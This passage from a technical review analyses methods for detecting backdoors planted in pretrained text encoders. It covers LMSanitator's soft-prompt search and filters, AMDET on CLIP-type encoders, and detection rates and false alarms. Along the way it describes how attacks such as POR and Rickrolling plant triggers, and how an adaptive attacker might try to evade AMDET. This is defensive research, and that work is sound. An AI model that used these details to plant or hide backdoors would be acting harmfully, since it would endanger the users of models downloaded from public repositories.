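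1. Fill the soft prompt with the embeddings of seven consecutive tokens from the vocabulary, and set the learning rate to its starting value.
2. Insert the soft prompt into batches of 32 clean sentences and compute the loss.
3. Adjust the seven vectors by gradient descent.
4. If any entry of the gradient exceeds 0.005, cut the learning rate to 1% of its starting value for the rest of the loop.
5. After two epochs, abandon the loop if it has not converged. Otherwise run two more.
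6. If the loss is below a threshold, store the output vector and the soft prompt.
7. Restart with seven other consecutive tokens, beginning 70 places further along in the vocabulary.

Step 4 changes the learning rate to deal with the flat surface. On a plateau the gradients are tiny, so a small learning rate would barely move the soft prompt. A large rate moves it across the plateau but would jump over the basin around a solution. The method therefore cuts the rate when the gradient becomes large, which is a sign that the search has reached the edge of a basin. A starting rate of 0.02 drops to 0.0002.

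LMSanitator abandons the loop and starts a new one from a different point, whereas DBS would raise the temperature and continue from the same point. Restarting takes little compute because step 5 stops a failing loop halfway.

If each loop has a 5% chance of success, as in the RoBERTa-large trial, 30 independent loops will all fail about 21% of the time. A loop count that works for most encoders can therefore fail on a large one with a single planted vector. An encoder with six planted vectors has more basins, so each loop is more likely to succeed.

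Step 6 of the published pseudocode compares the total loss with the threshold, but in their experiments Wei and colleagues apply the threshold, −0.1 by default, to the distance loss alone. A reimplementation that compared the total loss with −0.1 would pass nearly every loop, because the diversity term is usually close to −3 even for clean text.

Restart number s begins from the tokens at indices 70·s to 70·s + 6. A vocabulary of 30,522 tokens allows only 436 such starts, but the longer searches run for 1,000 loops, so the later restarts must follow an additional rule that the formula omits, such as wrapping around to the beginning of the vocabulary.

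### Steering away from vectors already found

Several restarts may end at the same planted vector, as they did on the two XLNet encoders in the comparison with PICCOLO. To encourage variety, the method adds a path loss with a weight of 0.5, which depends on the candidates c_1, c_2, … stored so far:

L_P = −max over i of MSE(f(x ⊕ P), c_i)

The path loss L_P is zero until the first candidate is stored. Wei and colleagues say it increases as the output moves closer to a stored candidate, so minimizing it should keep the search away from old solutions.

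The printed formula does this only while there is one candidate. With two or more, the maximum selects the candidate farthest from the current output, so the search moves away from the one it is least likely to return to. The loss should use a minimum instead, which would select the nearest candidate.

For example, between the vectors of +1s and −1s that attackers use, the MSE is 0 if they are identical, 2 if they are orthogonal and 4 if they are opposite. Suppose the search has already stored v and −v, and a third planted vector w is orthogonal to both.

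| Output ends at | MSE to v | MSE to −v | Path loss as printed | Path loss with the nearest candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v (already stored) | 0 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| −v (already stored) | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| w (new) | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

The search minimizes the loss, so the printed formula pushes it back toward v or −v, whereas the version that uses the nearest candidate pushes it toward w. If the two stored vectors were orthogonal instead of opposite, the printed formula would give the same value at either of them as at a new vector orthogonal to both, so it would not help the search find new vectors.

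The discrepancy may come from swapping the order of the minus sign and the maximum. The maximum of the negative MSEs, max over i of −MSE(f(x ⊕ P), c_i), equals minus the smallest MSE, which is the nearest-candidate version. Moving the minus sign outside the maximum gives the printed formula. However, the text accompanying the formula also describes taking the maximum of the MSE values, so if this is a slip, it appears in both the formula and the text.

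The experiments favour the nearest-candidate reading but don't settle it. Wei and colleagues removed the path loss and counted how many loops the search needed to find three distinct vectors, using 30 RoBERTa-base and 30 BERT-base-cased models with POR backdoors. On BERT-base-cased, the search without path loss found only two distinct vectors in 1,000 loops, whereas the full method found three in 53. The two readings of the formula are identical until the search has stored a second candidate, so only the search for the third vector could distinguish them. A formula that pulled the search back towards old vectors would probably do badly at that stage.

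Implementers should therefore check what the released code does, then use the nearest candidate. As of September 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed a public LMSanitator repository whose only activity was on 21 August 2023, so there is essentially one version to check.

False candidates can also influence the path loss. The algorithm stores a candidate as soon as the distance loss is low enough and filters the list only after mining ends. Until then, it treats false candidates as vectors it has already found, so the path loss may push the search away from places where nothing was planted. A defender could avoid this by filtering each candidate before adding it to the list.

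Raising the weight of the path loss makes the search less likely to converge to the same vector repeatedly, but if the weight is too high, the search doesn't converge at all. This fits the formula, since with a high weight the search lowers the total loss more by moving away from old candidates than by finding a point where the sentences agree. Wei and colleagues recommend a weight between 0.25 and 0.5.

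### What the ablations separate

The same experiment tested the learning-rate cut. Without it, finding three vectors on RoBERTa-base took many more loops but no more convergences. Few loops converged, but those that did were no more likely to return to old vectors. On BERT-base-cased, removing the cut did not have this effect.

Mining on BERT-base-cased converges readily but keeps finding the same vectors, while mining on RoBERTa-base rarely converges. The convergence counts from the PICCOLO comparison fit this pattern. The starting learning rates may explain part of the difference. For detection, Wei and colleagues started RoBERTa at 0.02 and BERT at 0.002, so BERT was already taking smaller steps before any reduction in the rate.

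These results cover one attack, POR, on two base-sized models. They show that each mechanism helps in at least one setting, but not how much either contributes on large encoders, where convergence is hardest.

### The filter on embedding values

LMSanitator's first filter discards a candidate if any coordinate of its soft prompt's seven vectors lies outside the range of values in the embedding table, because the extreme input, rather than a backdoor, may have caused the strange output.

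This restriction is much weaker than the one in DBS. In the earlier three-token vocabulary, with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), both coordinates range from −1 to 1, so the filter accepts every point in the square between those values. DBS accepts only the triangle whose corners are the three tokens. The point (1, 1), for example, passes the filter even though no mixture of the tokens can produce it. With 768 coordinates, the gap between the two regions is far greater. The filter rejects soft prompts whose values have grown too large, but it does not ensure that the remaining ones resemble text.

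The range check also happens only after the search, so a loop can run for all its epochs on a soft prompt that has drifted out of range before the defender learns that it was wasted. Clipping the vectors after each step would keep them within the allowed range, although the soft prompt might get stuck at the boundary.

### How much agreement the diversity threshold demands

The second filter removes candidates whose outputs have moved a long way without converging. Wei and colleagues saw this happen in clean models too, where the distance loss drops enough to bring the total loss below the threshold while the diversity loss stays high. They therefore discard every candidate whose diversity loss is above −3.446.

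The threshold requires an entropy of at least 3.446, a value that depends on the batch size of 32 sentences. Entropy over 32 values is at most ln 32, about 3.466, which it reaches when all the values are equal, so the threshold allows a shortfall of only 0.020. The threshold also implies that the method averages the entropy over the coordinates, because a sum over all 768 would be in the thousands.

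How small this shortfall is in terms of the outputs depends on how the method turns output values into probabilities. The paper does not specify this step, so here too a reimplementation should follow the released code. Some conversion is necessary because output values can be negative. A softmax is most likely, and Wei and colleagues exponentiate output vectors elsewhere in the paper to remove negative numbers. The limit of ln 32 does not prove it, since dividing absolute values by their sum would have the same limit. But that method would treat +1 and −1 as equal, making it a poor test of agreement.

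With a softmax, when a coordinate varies little across the batch, the entropy is about ln 32 minus half the coordinate's variance. An entropy 0.020 below ln 32 then corresponds to a variance of about 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. For a target vector made of +1s and −1s, the sentences have to agree to within about a fifth of the size of each coordinate, on average.

The threshold also allows very few sentences that do not respond to the soft prompt. Suppose half the target's coordinates are +1 and half are −1, and a sentence that does not respond produces all zeros. If 31 of the 32 sentences reach the target exactly and one does not respond, the average entropy is 3.447, which just passes. If two do not respond, the average is 3.432 and the candidate fails.

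Wei and colleagues say that the threshold should be lower for larger batches. Under the softmax reading, the allowed shortfall depends on the variance, not the number of sentences, so the defender subtracts 0.020 from the natural logarithm of the batch size and negates the result to get the threshold. For a batch of 64, this gives −(4.159 − 0.020) = −4.139. A defender who doubled the batch from 32 to 64 but kept the threshold at −3.446 would accept almost anything.

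An encoder can also pass this filter without a soft prompt. The filter measures the absolute spread of the outputs, and some encoders' outputs vary little from sentence to sentence even on clean text. If the standard deviation per coordinate is already 0.1, every batch of clean sentences passes, and detection depends entirely on the distance loss. This can be avoided by first computing the diversity loss on ordinary sentences and setting the threshold well below that value.

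Wei and colleagues tuned the thresholds with shadow models. For the two BERT models, they kept the diversity threshold at −3.446 and set the distance threshold to −0.2. For RoBERTa-base, they tightened these to −3.449 and −0.5. A distance loss of −0.2 means the outputs moved by about 0.45 per coordinate (the square root of 0.2), and −0.5 means about 0.71. Moving from outputs near zero to a target of +1s and −1s would give a distance loss of about −1, so a real vector could pass even the stricter distance threshold.

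### From a recovered vector back to tokens

The vector is enough for many purposes, because a defender can use it to reject the encoder, or keep the encoder and watch for inputs whose output resembles the vector. With the trigger's words, the defender can also search old logs for attacks and confirm that actual text can produce the suspicious output, which a soft prompt cannot show.

A recovered vector makes the search for those words easier, because it can serve as a fixed target. What follows is a derivation from the methods already described, and it has not been tested on text encoders. Let v̂ be the output that LMSanitator recovered, averaged over the batch, and μ the average output on clean sentences. Then search for tokens t that minimize

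K(t) = 1 − average over p of cos(f(x_p ⊕ t) − μ, v̂ − μ)

K is 0 when every sentence's output points in the direction of v̂. The search can reuse DBS's token mixtures and cooling, as a search with J can.

The invented example with two sentences, whose outputs lie at 0° and 60°, shows how K replaces the two separate conditions in J. Suppose the real trigger moves both outputs to 270° and LMSanitator has recovered a vector at 268°. The table leaves out the subtraction of μ to keep the numbers simple.

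| Insertion | x moves to | y moves to | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| trigger | 270° | 270° | 0.00 |
| word that turns both by 180° | 180° | 240° | 0.54 |
| word B | 120° | 180° | 1.41 |
| none | 0° | 60° | 1.46 |
| word A | 30° | 30° | 1.53 |

The trigger now scores best by a wide margin. The word that turns both sentences by 180° is a distant second, although it beats the trigger under a plain sum of the two losses. Word A, which brings the two sentences together in the wrong place, scores worse than no insertion, even though its convergence is perfect.

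A fixed target also lets the defender aim each search at a different trigger, which J does not allow. With K, the defender runs one search for each recovered vector, as DBS does for each label, but the vectors come from the encoder itself instead of from a surrogate head.

The cooling schedule needs a bound for when the loss is low enough. As a reference for this bound, the defender can compute K for the soft prompt that produced v̂ in stage one. If the soft prompt scores 0.03, the real trigger should score something similar, and a search stuck at 0.6 has probably found the wrong tokens. This avoids some of the calibration on clean encoders that J requires.

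Cosine is a better choice here than squared error because it ignores differences in overall vector length. When Wei and colleagues compared the vector they had designed for a RoBERTa-base model with the finished backdoor's output, the signs of the coordinates agreed but the values did not match exactly. A recovered vector may differ from the triggered output in the same way.

*TIJO* (2023) uses a two-stage search of this kind on models that answer questions about pictures. The first stage optimizes a one-token trigger in the question together with a trigger in the space of image features, a single vector added to the features of all 36 regions that a detector finds in the picture. The second stage optimizes a patch of 64 by 64 pixels, placed in the centre of clean pictures and scaled to 10% of their shorter side. Because pixels are continuous, this stage avoids the hardest part of searching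 for a text trigger, which is ending at a real token.

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues similarly search for the target instead of the trigger, but in generative language models. They try every vocabulary token as the first word of the attacker's planted response and check whether the model continues it in the same way across many unrelated prompts. They also tried to find the trigger and target together, using a loss that needs no labels and makes the model's output distributions for different prompts as similar as possible. They chose the target one token at a time. On a LLaMA2-7B model with a planted sentence as the trigger, they ran four discrete optimizers, including Shen's earlier DBS, for 1,000 iterations each. The loss oscillated strongly, especially when the search moved to the next target token, and the optimization failed to identify either the trigger or the target.

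This is a reason to fix the target before looking for tokens, but it applies only partly to encoders. A generated response has many tokens, and each one the search adds is another condition the trigger must keep satisfying. An encoder has a single target vector, so the objective of a search with J would not keep changing in this way. The target would still shift as the trigger changes, because J rewards agreement anywhere far enough from the clean outputs. K removes that source of instability.

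K does not remove the narrow basin that Wei and colleagues plotted around a POR trigger. The second stage is still a search over tokens, and it may fail for the same reasons PICCOLO did. Such a failure is hard to interpret, because the vector may be a false alarm that no text can produce, or the optimizer may have missed tokens that do produce it.

Some recovered vectors correspond to no single trigger. Wei and colleagues found that LMSanitator also returned vectors the attacker had not designed, and traced them to combinations of planted ones. In one model, inserting both "qt" and "pt" gave an output very similar to such an unintended vector. A token search aimed at that vector would have to find both words at once, so a search with too few positions would fail even though the encoder is backdoored. Running the second stage on every recovered vector, with enough positions for two triggers,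 reduces this risk but makes the search larger.

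## Inverting a hidden feature in the text encoders of vision-language models

LMSanitator compares the suspect encoder only with a copy of itself. But a suspicious download is often a modified version of a well-known model, so many defenders can compare it with the original, which is more useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues introduced a method that does this, AMDET, in *Assimilation Matters* in December 2025. It scans the text encoders of vision-language models such as OpenAI's CLIP, whose text and image encoders are trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion use CLIP's text encoder to read prompts, usually without further training that could weaken a backdoor.

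### Target vectors taken from real text

Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, showed how to plant such a backdoor in under two minutes. Like POR, their attack trains one copy of the encoder using a frozen copy as the reference. On triggered text, the trained copy learns to produce the frozen copy's output for a prompt the attacker chose, such as a description of the singer Rick Astley. The trigger can be a Cyrillic "o" that looks exactly like a Latin one.

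POR's target vectors are artificial patterns of +1s and −1s, but here the target is the clean encoder's output for a real sentence, so the output itself is not suspicious. The backdoor is detectable because unrelated sentences produce that same output.

AMDET was tested on this attack, which Wang and colleagues call text-on-text, and on a text-on-pair version whose target is the vector of a picture. In both, a fixed trigger overrides the whole sentence. Struppek and colleagues also built a second kind of backdoor that changes only one attribute, for example by turning the generated picture black and white. AMDET does not cover these partial backdoors because it assumes that the trigger sends every sentence to a single target.

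### Tokens that grow alike within one sentence

For a sentence with N tokens and outputs x_1 to x_N, Wang and colleagues compute

Sim = (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j cos(x_i, x_j)

This average is almost always higher for triggered text than for clean text, which they call feature assimilation. They compared 375 triggered and 375 clean samples on each of three architectures, and the triggered samples typically scored around 0.8.

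LMSanitator and the objective J measure a different kind of agreement, between the outputs of different sentences. Neither kind implies the other. Suppose two sentences have two tokens each, and every output is a two-dimensional vector described by its angle.

| Insertion | Tokens of sentence 1 | Tokens of sentence 2 | Sim within each sentence | Cosine between the first tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
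| none | 0°, 60° | 90°, 150° | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| assimilation only | 200°, 200° | 290°, 290° | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| first token sent to a target | 285°, 60° | 285°, 150° | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| all tokens sent to a target | 285°, 285° | 285°, 285° | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The third row resembles a backdoor that moves only the CLS output. It makes the sentences converge while the tokens within each sentence become less alike. (The starting value of 0.75 is high because the formula also compares each token with itself, which matters little in longer texts.)

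Wang and colleagues trace assimilation to attention. Each attention layer updates every token with a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens that token attends to. For the prompt "zzzz a man with glasses", the clean encoder puts most of its attention on the start-of-text marker, but the backdoored encoder puts most of it on the trigger, "zzzz". During backdoor training, this shift in attention and the rise in similarity happened almost together.

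Attention is concentrated on one token in both encoders, so concentration alone can't explain the difference. The paper's proof assumes that the vector contributed by the opening marker is small compared with those of ordinary words, while the trigger's is not. For example, suppose every token gives 90% of its attention to the dominant token and 10% to itself, and all the contributed vectors are at right angles. If the marker's vector has length 1 and the words' vectors have length 3, two tokens receive the updates (0.9, 0.3, 0) and (0.9, 0, 0.3), whose cosine is 0.90. If a trigger of length 3 replaces the marker, the first entry becomes 2.7 and the cosine rises to 0.99. This calculation covers only one layer's update, which the encoder then adds to the token's earlier vector, so it makes assimilation plausible but doesn't establish how far it goes.

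### One free vector and three losses

Because text is discrete and the defender doesn't know the trigger's length, AMDET inserts a single free vector v after the opening marker and adjusts it by gradient descent. If the search succeeds, v is a feature that activates the backdoor, and the encoder's output for a sentence containing v is an estimate of the target vector. The search doesn't recover the trigger's words.

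With f for the suspect encoder and f_a for the clean original, which the paper calls the anchor model, the loss is

L(v) = L_assimilation + λ · L_deviation + γ · L_anchor

- L_assimilation is minus the sum of cos(x_i, x_j) over all pairs of tokens in the sentence with v inserted.
- L_deviation is cos(f(x), f(x ⊕ v)), the displacement loss D from the token search.
- L_anchor is cos(f(x ⊕ v), f_a(x ⊕ v)), which is low when the two encoders react differently to the same altered sentence.

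Each term is summed over the sentences, and none compares one sentence with another. AMDET instead relies on v dominating every sentence so strongly that the outputs end up in the same place.

The anchor loss separates planted behaviour from behaviour that the original encoder already had. Suppose two candidate vectors both give perfect assimilation and turn the suspect encoder's output by 120°. The first also turns the original encoder's output by 120°, so its anchor term is 1. The second turns the original's output by only 10°, which leaves the two outputs 110° apart and gives an anchor term of −0.34. Without the anchor term, the candidates would tie. With both weights at 1 and similarities averaged over token pairs, the total loss is −0.50 for the first and −1.84 for the second.

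The size of this gap depends on details that the paper leaves unclear. It gives λ and γ as 0.1 in the description of the method but as 1 in the experimental settings. At 0.1, the two scores would be −0.95 and −1.08, which are much closer. The assimilation loss, as printed, also sums over token pairs instead of averaging them, so a 20-token sentence contributes 400 terms, while each of the other losses contributes one. Anyone reimplementing AMDET should take both choices from the released code.

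### Features that nobody planted

When Wang and colleagues ran the search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, they found a vector that behaved like a trigger. With this vector in the prompt, Stable Diffusion produced nearly the same picture whatever else the prompt contained. They call this a natural backdoor feature and compare it to universal adversarial perturbations, which are small changes that mislead a model on almost any input. The finding isn't evidence that someone attacked CLIP. The vector came from optimization, and there may be no text that produces it.

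The loss does not limit how large v can grow, which may make such features easier to find. LMSanitator rejects soft prompts whose values lie outside the range of the embedding table, and AMDET could use the same check.

AMDET instead examines the shape of the loss around v. It moves v along two perpendicular directions, computes the loss at a grid of points, and estimates the curvature at each point as the two eigenvalues of a 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives. Both eigenvalues are positive in a bowl, and one is negative on a saddle. The loss surfaces were smooth bowls for backdoored encoders and irregular for benign ones.

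Wang and colleagues' explanation for this pattern is less convincing than the pattern itself. They argue that the attacker's training made v a minimum in backdoored encoders, whereas in benign encoders v came from a later search. But the defender's search finds v in both cases, and a search that converges ends near a minimum in a benign encoder too. The pattern may instead arise because the attacker's training creates a wider, smoother basin around v.

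AMDET flags the encoder when all three of these conditions hold:

1. In at least 99% of test sentences, the average similarity between tokens is above 0.8.
2. In at least 95% of them, the cosine between the outputs with and without v is below 0.
3. At least 80% of the curvature values are positive.

If the search does not meet all the conditions at once within two passes through the data, the method classifies the encoder as benign. The anchor guides the search but is not part of any of the conditions.

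### Results on 3,600 encoders

The test set covered CLIP, LongCLIP (a version for longer texts) and SigLIP, which uses a different training objective. For each combination of architecture and attack, Wang and colleagues trained 20 backdoored encoders at every trigger length from one to 15 tokens, or 300 per combination and 1,800 in total. They also fine-tuned 1,800 benign encoders on ordinary image captions. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall, assuming the benign encoders were also split evenly across the combinations.

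| Encoder | Attack | Backdoored encoders caught | False alarms | Cosine to true target | Seconds per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | text-on-text | 91.7% | 13% | 0.86 | 377 |
| CLIP | text-on-pair | 90.7% | 13% | 0.88 | 336 |
| LongCLIP | text-on-text | 98.0% | 13% | 0.83 | 221 |
| LongCLIP | text-on-pair | 94.7% | 13% | 0.83 | 293 |
| SigLIP | text-on-text | 79.7% | 0% | 0.51 | 386 |
| SigLIP | text-on-pair | 78.7% | 0% | 0.49 | 333 |

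Overall, AMDET classified about 90% of the encoders correctly, taking about five and a half minutes per scan on an RTX 4090. On SigLIP it raised no false alarms but missed a fifth of the backdoors. The target vectors it recovered there pointed about 60° away from the real ones, which makes them a poor basis for searching for the trigger's tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that SigLIP's outputs are more spread out.

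In the ablation study on CLIP, which removed one loss at a time, the complete method caught 97.3% of the backdoors, but its precision was 75.7%, against 87% in the main test. With equal numbers of benign and backdoored encoders, that means a false alarm rate of about 31%, more than twice the 13% in the table. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the table's figure may be optimistic even for CLIP.

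Without the deviation loss, AMDET still detected every backdoor, but many more false alarms reduced its precision to 55.8%, even though Wang and colleagues describe this loss as mostly a stabilizer. AMDET detected 48.6% of the backdoors without the assimilation loss and none without the anchor loss.

The evaluation also includes an attacker who knows the method and adds a penalty on token similarity during backdoor training. At the strongest setting, the attack still succeeded 97.5% of the time, and AMDET detected about 97% of the encoders. The reported figures don't show how much the penalty lowered the similarity. AMDET may have kept working because the penalty failed to suppress assimilation, in which case a better-designed penalty could defeat it.

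### What the clean original adds to a soft-prompt search

AMDET's recall of zero without its anchor is surprising, because LMSanitator detects backdoors without a clean model. LMSanitator gives the unaltered sentence to an auxiliary copy of the suspect encoder, to measure how far the insertion shifts the suspect encoder's output. AMDET instead gives the altered sentence to its anchor, a different encoder, to check whether the output of an unmodified encoder would have shifted the same way.

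The kind of target may explain why AMDET needs the second answer. LMSanitator was tested on attacks whose artificial target vectors lie far from ordinary outputs. In a CLIP encoder backdoored to produce "cat", a free vector could push the output towards "cat" or many other real meanings without using the backdoor, and the original encoder would respond in the same way. These natural features may be easier to reach than the planted one. The curvature condition would then reject them, and the scan would find no backdoor. Running LMSanitator on the same CLIP encoders would test this hypothesis.

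LMSanitator keeps restarting its search to collect every planted vector, while AMDET stops at the first one that passes. Stopping there suits deciding whether an encoder has a backdoor, but it leaves any other targets undiscovered.

Comparing an encoder with its clean original can reveal tampering without a search. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, gave clean and backdoored CLIP encoders the same trigger-free prompts and measured 1 minus the cosine between their outputs. For a black-and-white style backdoor, this difference was 9.43 times as large on prompts related to the style as on neutral prompts. The ratio was 3.17 for a blur style and 1.50 for a backdoor that inserts a dog. The method works on the attribute backdoors that AMDET excludes, but the researchers knew which concept to test. A defender would have to try many concepts and allow for the changes that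 harmless fine-tuning causes.

### When the anchor fails

Like the clean reference in the retriever defence, the anchor must be closely related to the suspect. The requirement is strict in AMDET because v is a point in the suspect's embedding space. The anchor's embeddings must have the same width, and the same directions must mean roughly the same thing in both encoders. Separately trained encoders don't meet this condition even if they share an architecture, so an encoder trained from scratch has no usable anchor.

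AMDET also can't check the original CLIP model for backdoors, only versions modified after its release. If the suspect and the anchor are the same model, their outputs are identical and the anchor loss is 1 for every v. The loss then has no gradient, which is equivalent to removing it, and removing it reduced detection to zero in the ablation.

A backdoored original is worse than having no original. If both encoders contain the same backdoor, the real trigger sends both to the same target, so the anchor loss treats the planted behaviour as normal and steers the search away from it. The modified copy would then look clean unless it also contained a second backdoor.

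Public models can carry such behaviour even when no one has attacked them. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found that similar pictures of a birthday cake, all with the same caption, appear 798 times in a widely used training set. They recovered a visual trigger from a publicly released OpenCLIP model trained on a larger set of the same kind, and the trigger redirected 98.92% of test pictures. This doesn't prove that any public text encoder has a backdoor, because the trigger works on images, but it shows that a well-known public model isn't necessarily a safe anchor.

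The anchor also doesn't help when the attacker does not modify the encoder. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) studies a service provider that tunes a prompt for CLIP and hides the backdoor in it. The encoders remain identical to the originals, so scanning them cannot reveal the backdoor.

### Whether it would work on BERT

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of AMDET on BERT-type encoders. Its own experiments cover only CLIP, LongCLIP and SigLIP.

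The attention mechanism has a parallel in BERT. Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, found that triggers draw attention away from other tokens in backdoored sentiment classifiers. In 80% to 93% of the backdoored models and at most 1% of the clean ones, this happened in at least one attention head that normally focuses on separators such as CLS or a comma. However, those backdoors targeted a label, and only some of the separator-focused heads were affected, about 14 of 47 in models trained on film reviews. A trigger can evidently take over part of BERT's attention without making all the tokens alike.

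The attacks on encoders are a stronger reason for doubt. POR's usual version keeps every token except CLS near its clean value, which works against assimilation. For example, if the outputs of 20 tokens have a cosine of 0.4 with one another, Sim is 0.43. If the trigger then makes CLS orthogonal to the rest, Sim falls to 0.39, well below the 0.8 that AMDET requires. BToP moves only the MASK output, so it should cause the same problem. POR's version for named entity recognition sends every token to the target, so it should produce strong assimilation.

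The anchor loss is more likely to work, since the original BERT and RoBERTa releases are public. A sensible adaptation would keep the anchor and deviation losses, replace assimilation with agreement between sentences, and run the search separately on the CLS and MASK outputs. The thresholds would also need to be recalibrated. For example, an artificial target orthogonal to the clean output has a cosine of 0 with it, so it narrowly fails AMDET's second condition even when the search finds it exactly.

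## How reliably recovered vectors identify a backdoored encoder

AMDET has no published results on BERT or RoBERTa, but LMSanitator does. Wei and colleagues tested it on 960 encoders, half of them backdoored, and it classified 92.8% correctly. When a defender scans downloads from a public repository, though, most alarms may be false, because backdoors are presumably much rarer there than in this test.

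### The test on 960 encoders

The test covered the base and large versions of RoBERTa and BERT (cased). For each architecture, Wei and colleagues made 30 backdoored encoders with each of four attacks: POR, NeuBA, BToP and POR-NER, their name for the POR variant that moves the outputs of all ordinary tokens. Each encoder had six triggers drawn from a pool of 200, half single words and half two-word phrases. The researchers trained replacements for encoders whose backdoor had not fully converged, and paired each group of 30 with 30 clean encoders.

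LMSanitator ran 30 fuzz loops per encoder and flagged the encoder if at least one vector passed the filters. The table gives error counts from the published results, with each missed-attack entry out of 30 encoders and each false-alarm entry out of 120.

| Encoder | False alarms | Missed POR | Missed NeuBA | Missed BToP | Missed POR-NER | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 8 | 2 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 85.4% |
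| RoBERTa-base | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.6% |
| BERT-large | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 93.3% |
| BERT-base | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 97.9% |
| All | 29 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 92.8% |

LMSanitator raised 29 false alarms on 480 clean encoders (6.0%) and missed 40 of the 480 backdoored ones (8.3%). RoBERTa-large alone accounts for 27 of the misses, and the two large encoders together for 35. NeuBA and POR-NER account for 37. (The paper prints an accuracy of 93.3% for RoBERTa-base on ordinary tokens, but one error in 60 is 98.3%.)

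Wei and colleagues attribute the misses on large encoders to the search converging less easily there. The thresholds support this. RoBERTa-large had the most lenient distance threshold of the four, −0.1, and still had the most misses, so the search was probably failing to reach the vectors at all. NeuBA may be harder because, as Wei and colleagues suspect, some clean sentences also trigger its backdoor. If a clean sentence's output already lies near a planted vector, moving it there shifts it only slightly, and the distance loss barely falls. The researchers offer no explanation for POR-NER.

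The results also cover only backdoors that were trained successfully. Yan and colleagues found that the accuracy of classifier scanners depends heavily on how intensively the attacker trained the backdoor, and nobody appears to have repeated that experiment with LMSanitator. When Wei and colleagues trained backdoors to weaken displacement or convergence, detection became less reliable, but the attacks generally became weaker too.

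### What the clean encoders were

Wei and colleagues made the clean encoders by fine-tuning the original Hugging Face models on six sentence classification datasets, with 20 random seeds each. They did not fine-tune the backdoored encoders this way after the attacks, which train on Wikipedia text or books.

This may have inflated the false alarms. Fine-tuning a spam classifier teaches the encoder to produce one cluster of CLS outputs for spam and another for legitimate messages. A soft prompt that makes every message look like spam would then move the outputs for legitimate messages a long way and bring all the outputs together, which is what LMSanitator looks for. The counts fit this explanation, since 24 of the 29 false alarms came from the 240 scans of the CLS output (10%) and five from the 240 scans of the other outputs (2%). The paper does not break the false alarms down by dataset,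 which would help test the explanation. It also does not report how often LMSanitator flags encoders that have not been fine-tuned for classification, although defenders will often be scanning such encoders.

The average false-alarm rate of 6% understates the rate a defender would face. The researchers knew which output each attack had moved and scanned only that one. A defender who doesn't know the attack has to scan CLS, MASK and the ordinary tokens, which had false-alarm rates of 10%, 3.3% and 0.8%. The chance that at least one scan flags a clean encoder is therefore between 10%, if the false alarms fall on the same encoders, and about 14%, if they never overlap.

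### Calibration without labels

Wei and colleagues set LMSanitator's distance threshold, diversity threshold and starting learning rate using shadow models, which are encoders that the defender backdoors on purpose. They trained five per architecture, all with BToP. The defender needs no class labels, because BToP plants its vectors using ordinary text, but must be able to carry out the attack and must repeat the procedure for every new architecture.

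LMSanitator did best on BToP, the attack used for calibration, missing one of 120 backdoored encoders and falsely flagging four of the 120 matching clean ones. It missed two of 120 POR encoders, so the thresholds transfer to at least one other attack. But it caught only 85% of NeuBA encoders, and that rate may better indicate how well it would detect an attack the defender has not anticipated.

A defender can use backdoored shadow models to measure how low the losses go when an encoder has a backdoor, but the false alarm rate depends on how low they go in clean encoders. RoBERTa-base had the strictest thresholds of the four architectures and no misses, yet it produced 13 false alarms. Even stricter thresholds might have removed some of these without missing any backdoors. A defender could find out by scanning a few dozen clean encoders before setting the thresholds.

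### More loops or fewer

The number of planted vectors affects how many loops a scan needs. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues planted only one or two POR vectors in each encoder and again ran LMSanitator on 30 encoders per setting. On RoBERTa-large, it detected 77% of the encoders with one single-word trigger and 80% with one phrase trigger. With two vectors, the rates rose to 83% for single words and 93% for phrases. On the other three architectures, it detected at least 90% of the encoders in every setting.

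If each loop has a 5% chance of converging, all 30 loops should fail 21% of the time. The results for one vector match this rate, so most of these misses probably come from running too few loops. With 100 loops, the expected failure rate would fall to under 1%.

Extra loops also give a clean encoder more chances to produce a false candidate. LMSanitator flagged 6.7% of the clean RoBERTa-large encoders after 30 loops. If every loop on every clean encoder were equally likely to cause a false alarm, 100 loops would flag about 20%. The real increase is probably smaller because some encoders are likely more prone to false alarms than others, but a defender who adds loops should recheck the false alarm rate.

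Wei and colleagues recommend more loops for large encoders and fewer for small ones, because they found misses more common on large models and false alarms more common on base models. Their counts support the finding about misses but not the one about false alarms, since the large encoders had 16 false alarms and the base encoders had 13. All 13 were on RoBERTa-base. BERT-base had none, so running fewer loops on it would have gained nothing.

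### What an alarm is worth

Nobody knows how many public encoders contain backdoors. If one in 1,000 does and a defender scans 100,000, LMSanitator would flag about 92 of the 100 backdoored encoders and about 6,036 (6.0%) of the 99,900 clean ones. Only about 1.5% of the 6,128 alarms would be real.

The same calculation for other shares gives the following.

| Encoders with a backdoor | Alarms that are real | Unflagged encoders that have a backdoor |
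|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 94% | 8.1% |

The last row describes the test, where nearly every alarm was correct. In the first row, an alarm raises the probability of a backdoor from 0.1% to 1.5%, which is a reason to look more closely but not to accuse the uploader. A scan without an alarm is more useful, since it lowers the probability from one in 1,000 to about one in 11,000. This holds only for the four kinds of backdoor tested.

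These figures use the average false alarm rate. A defender who scans all three outputs would have a false alarm rate of 10% to 14%, and fewer than 1% of the alarms would be real.

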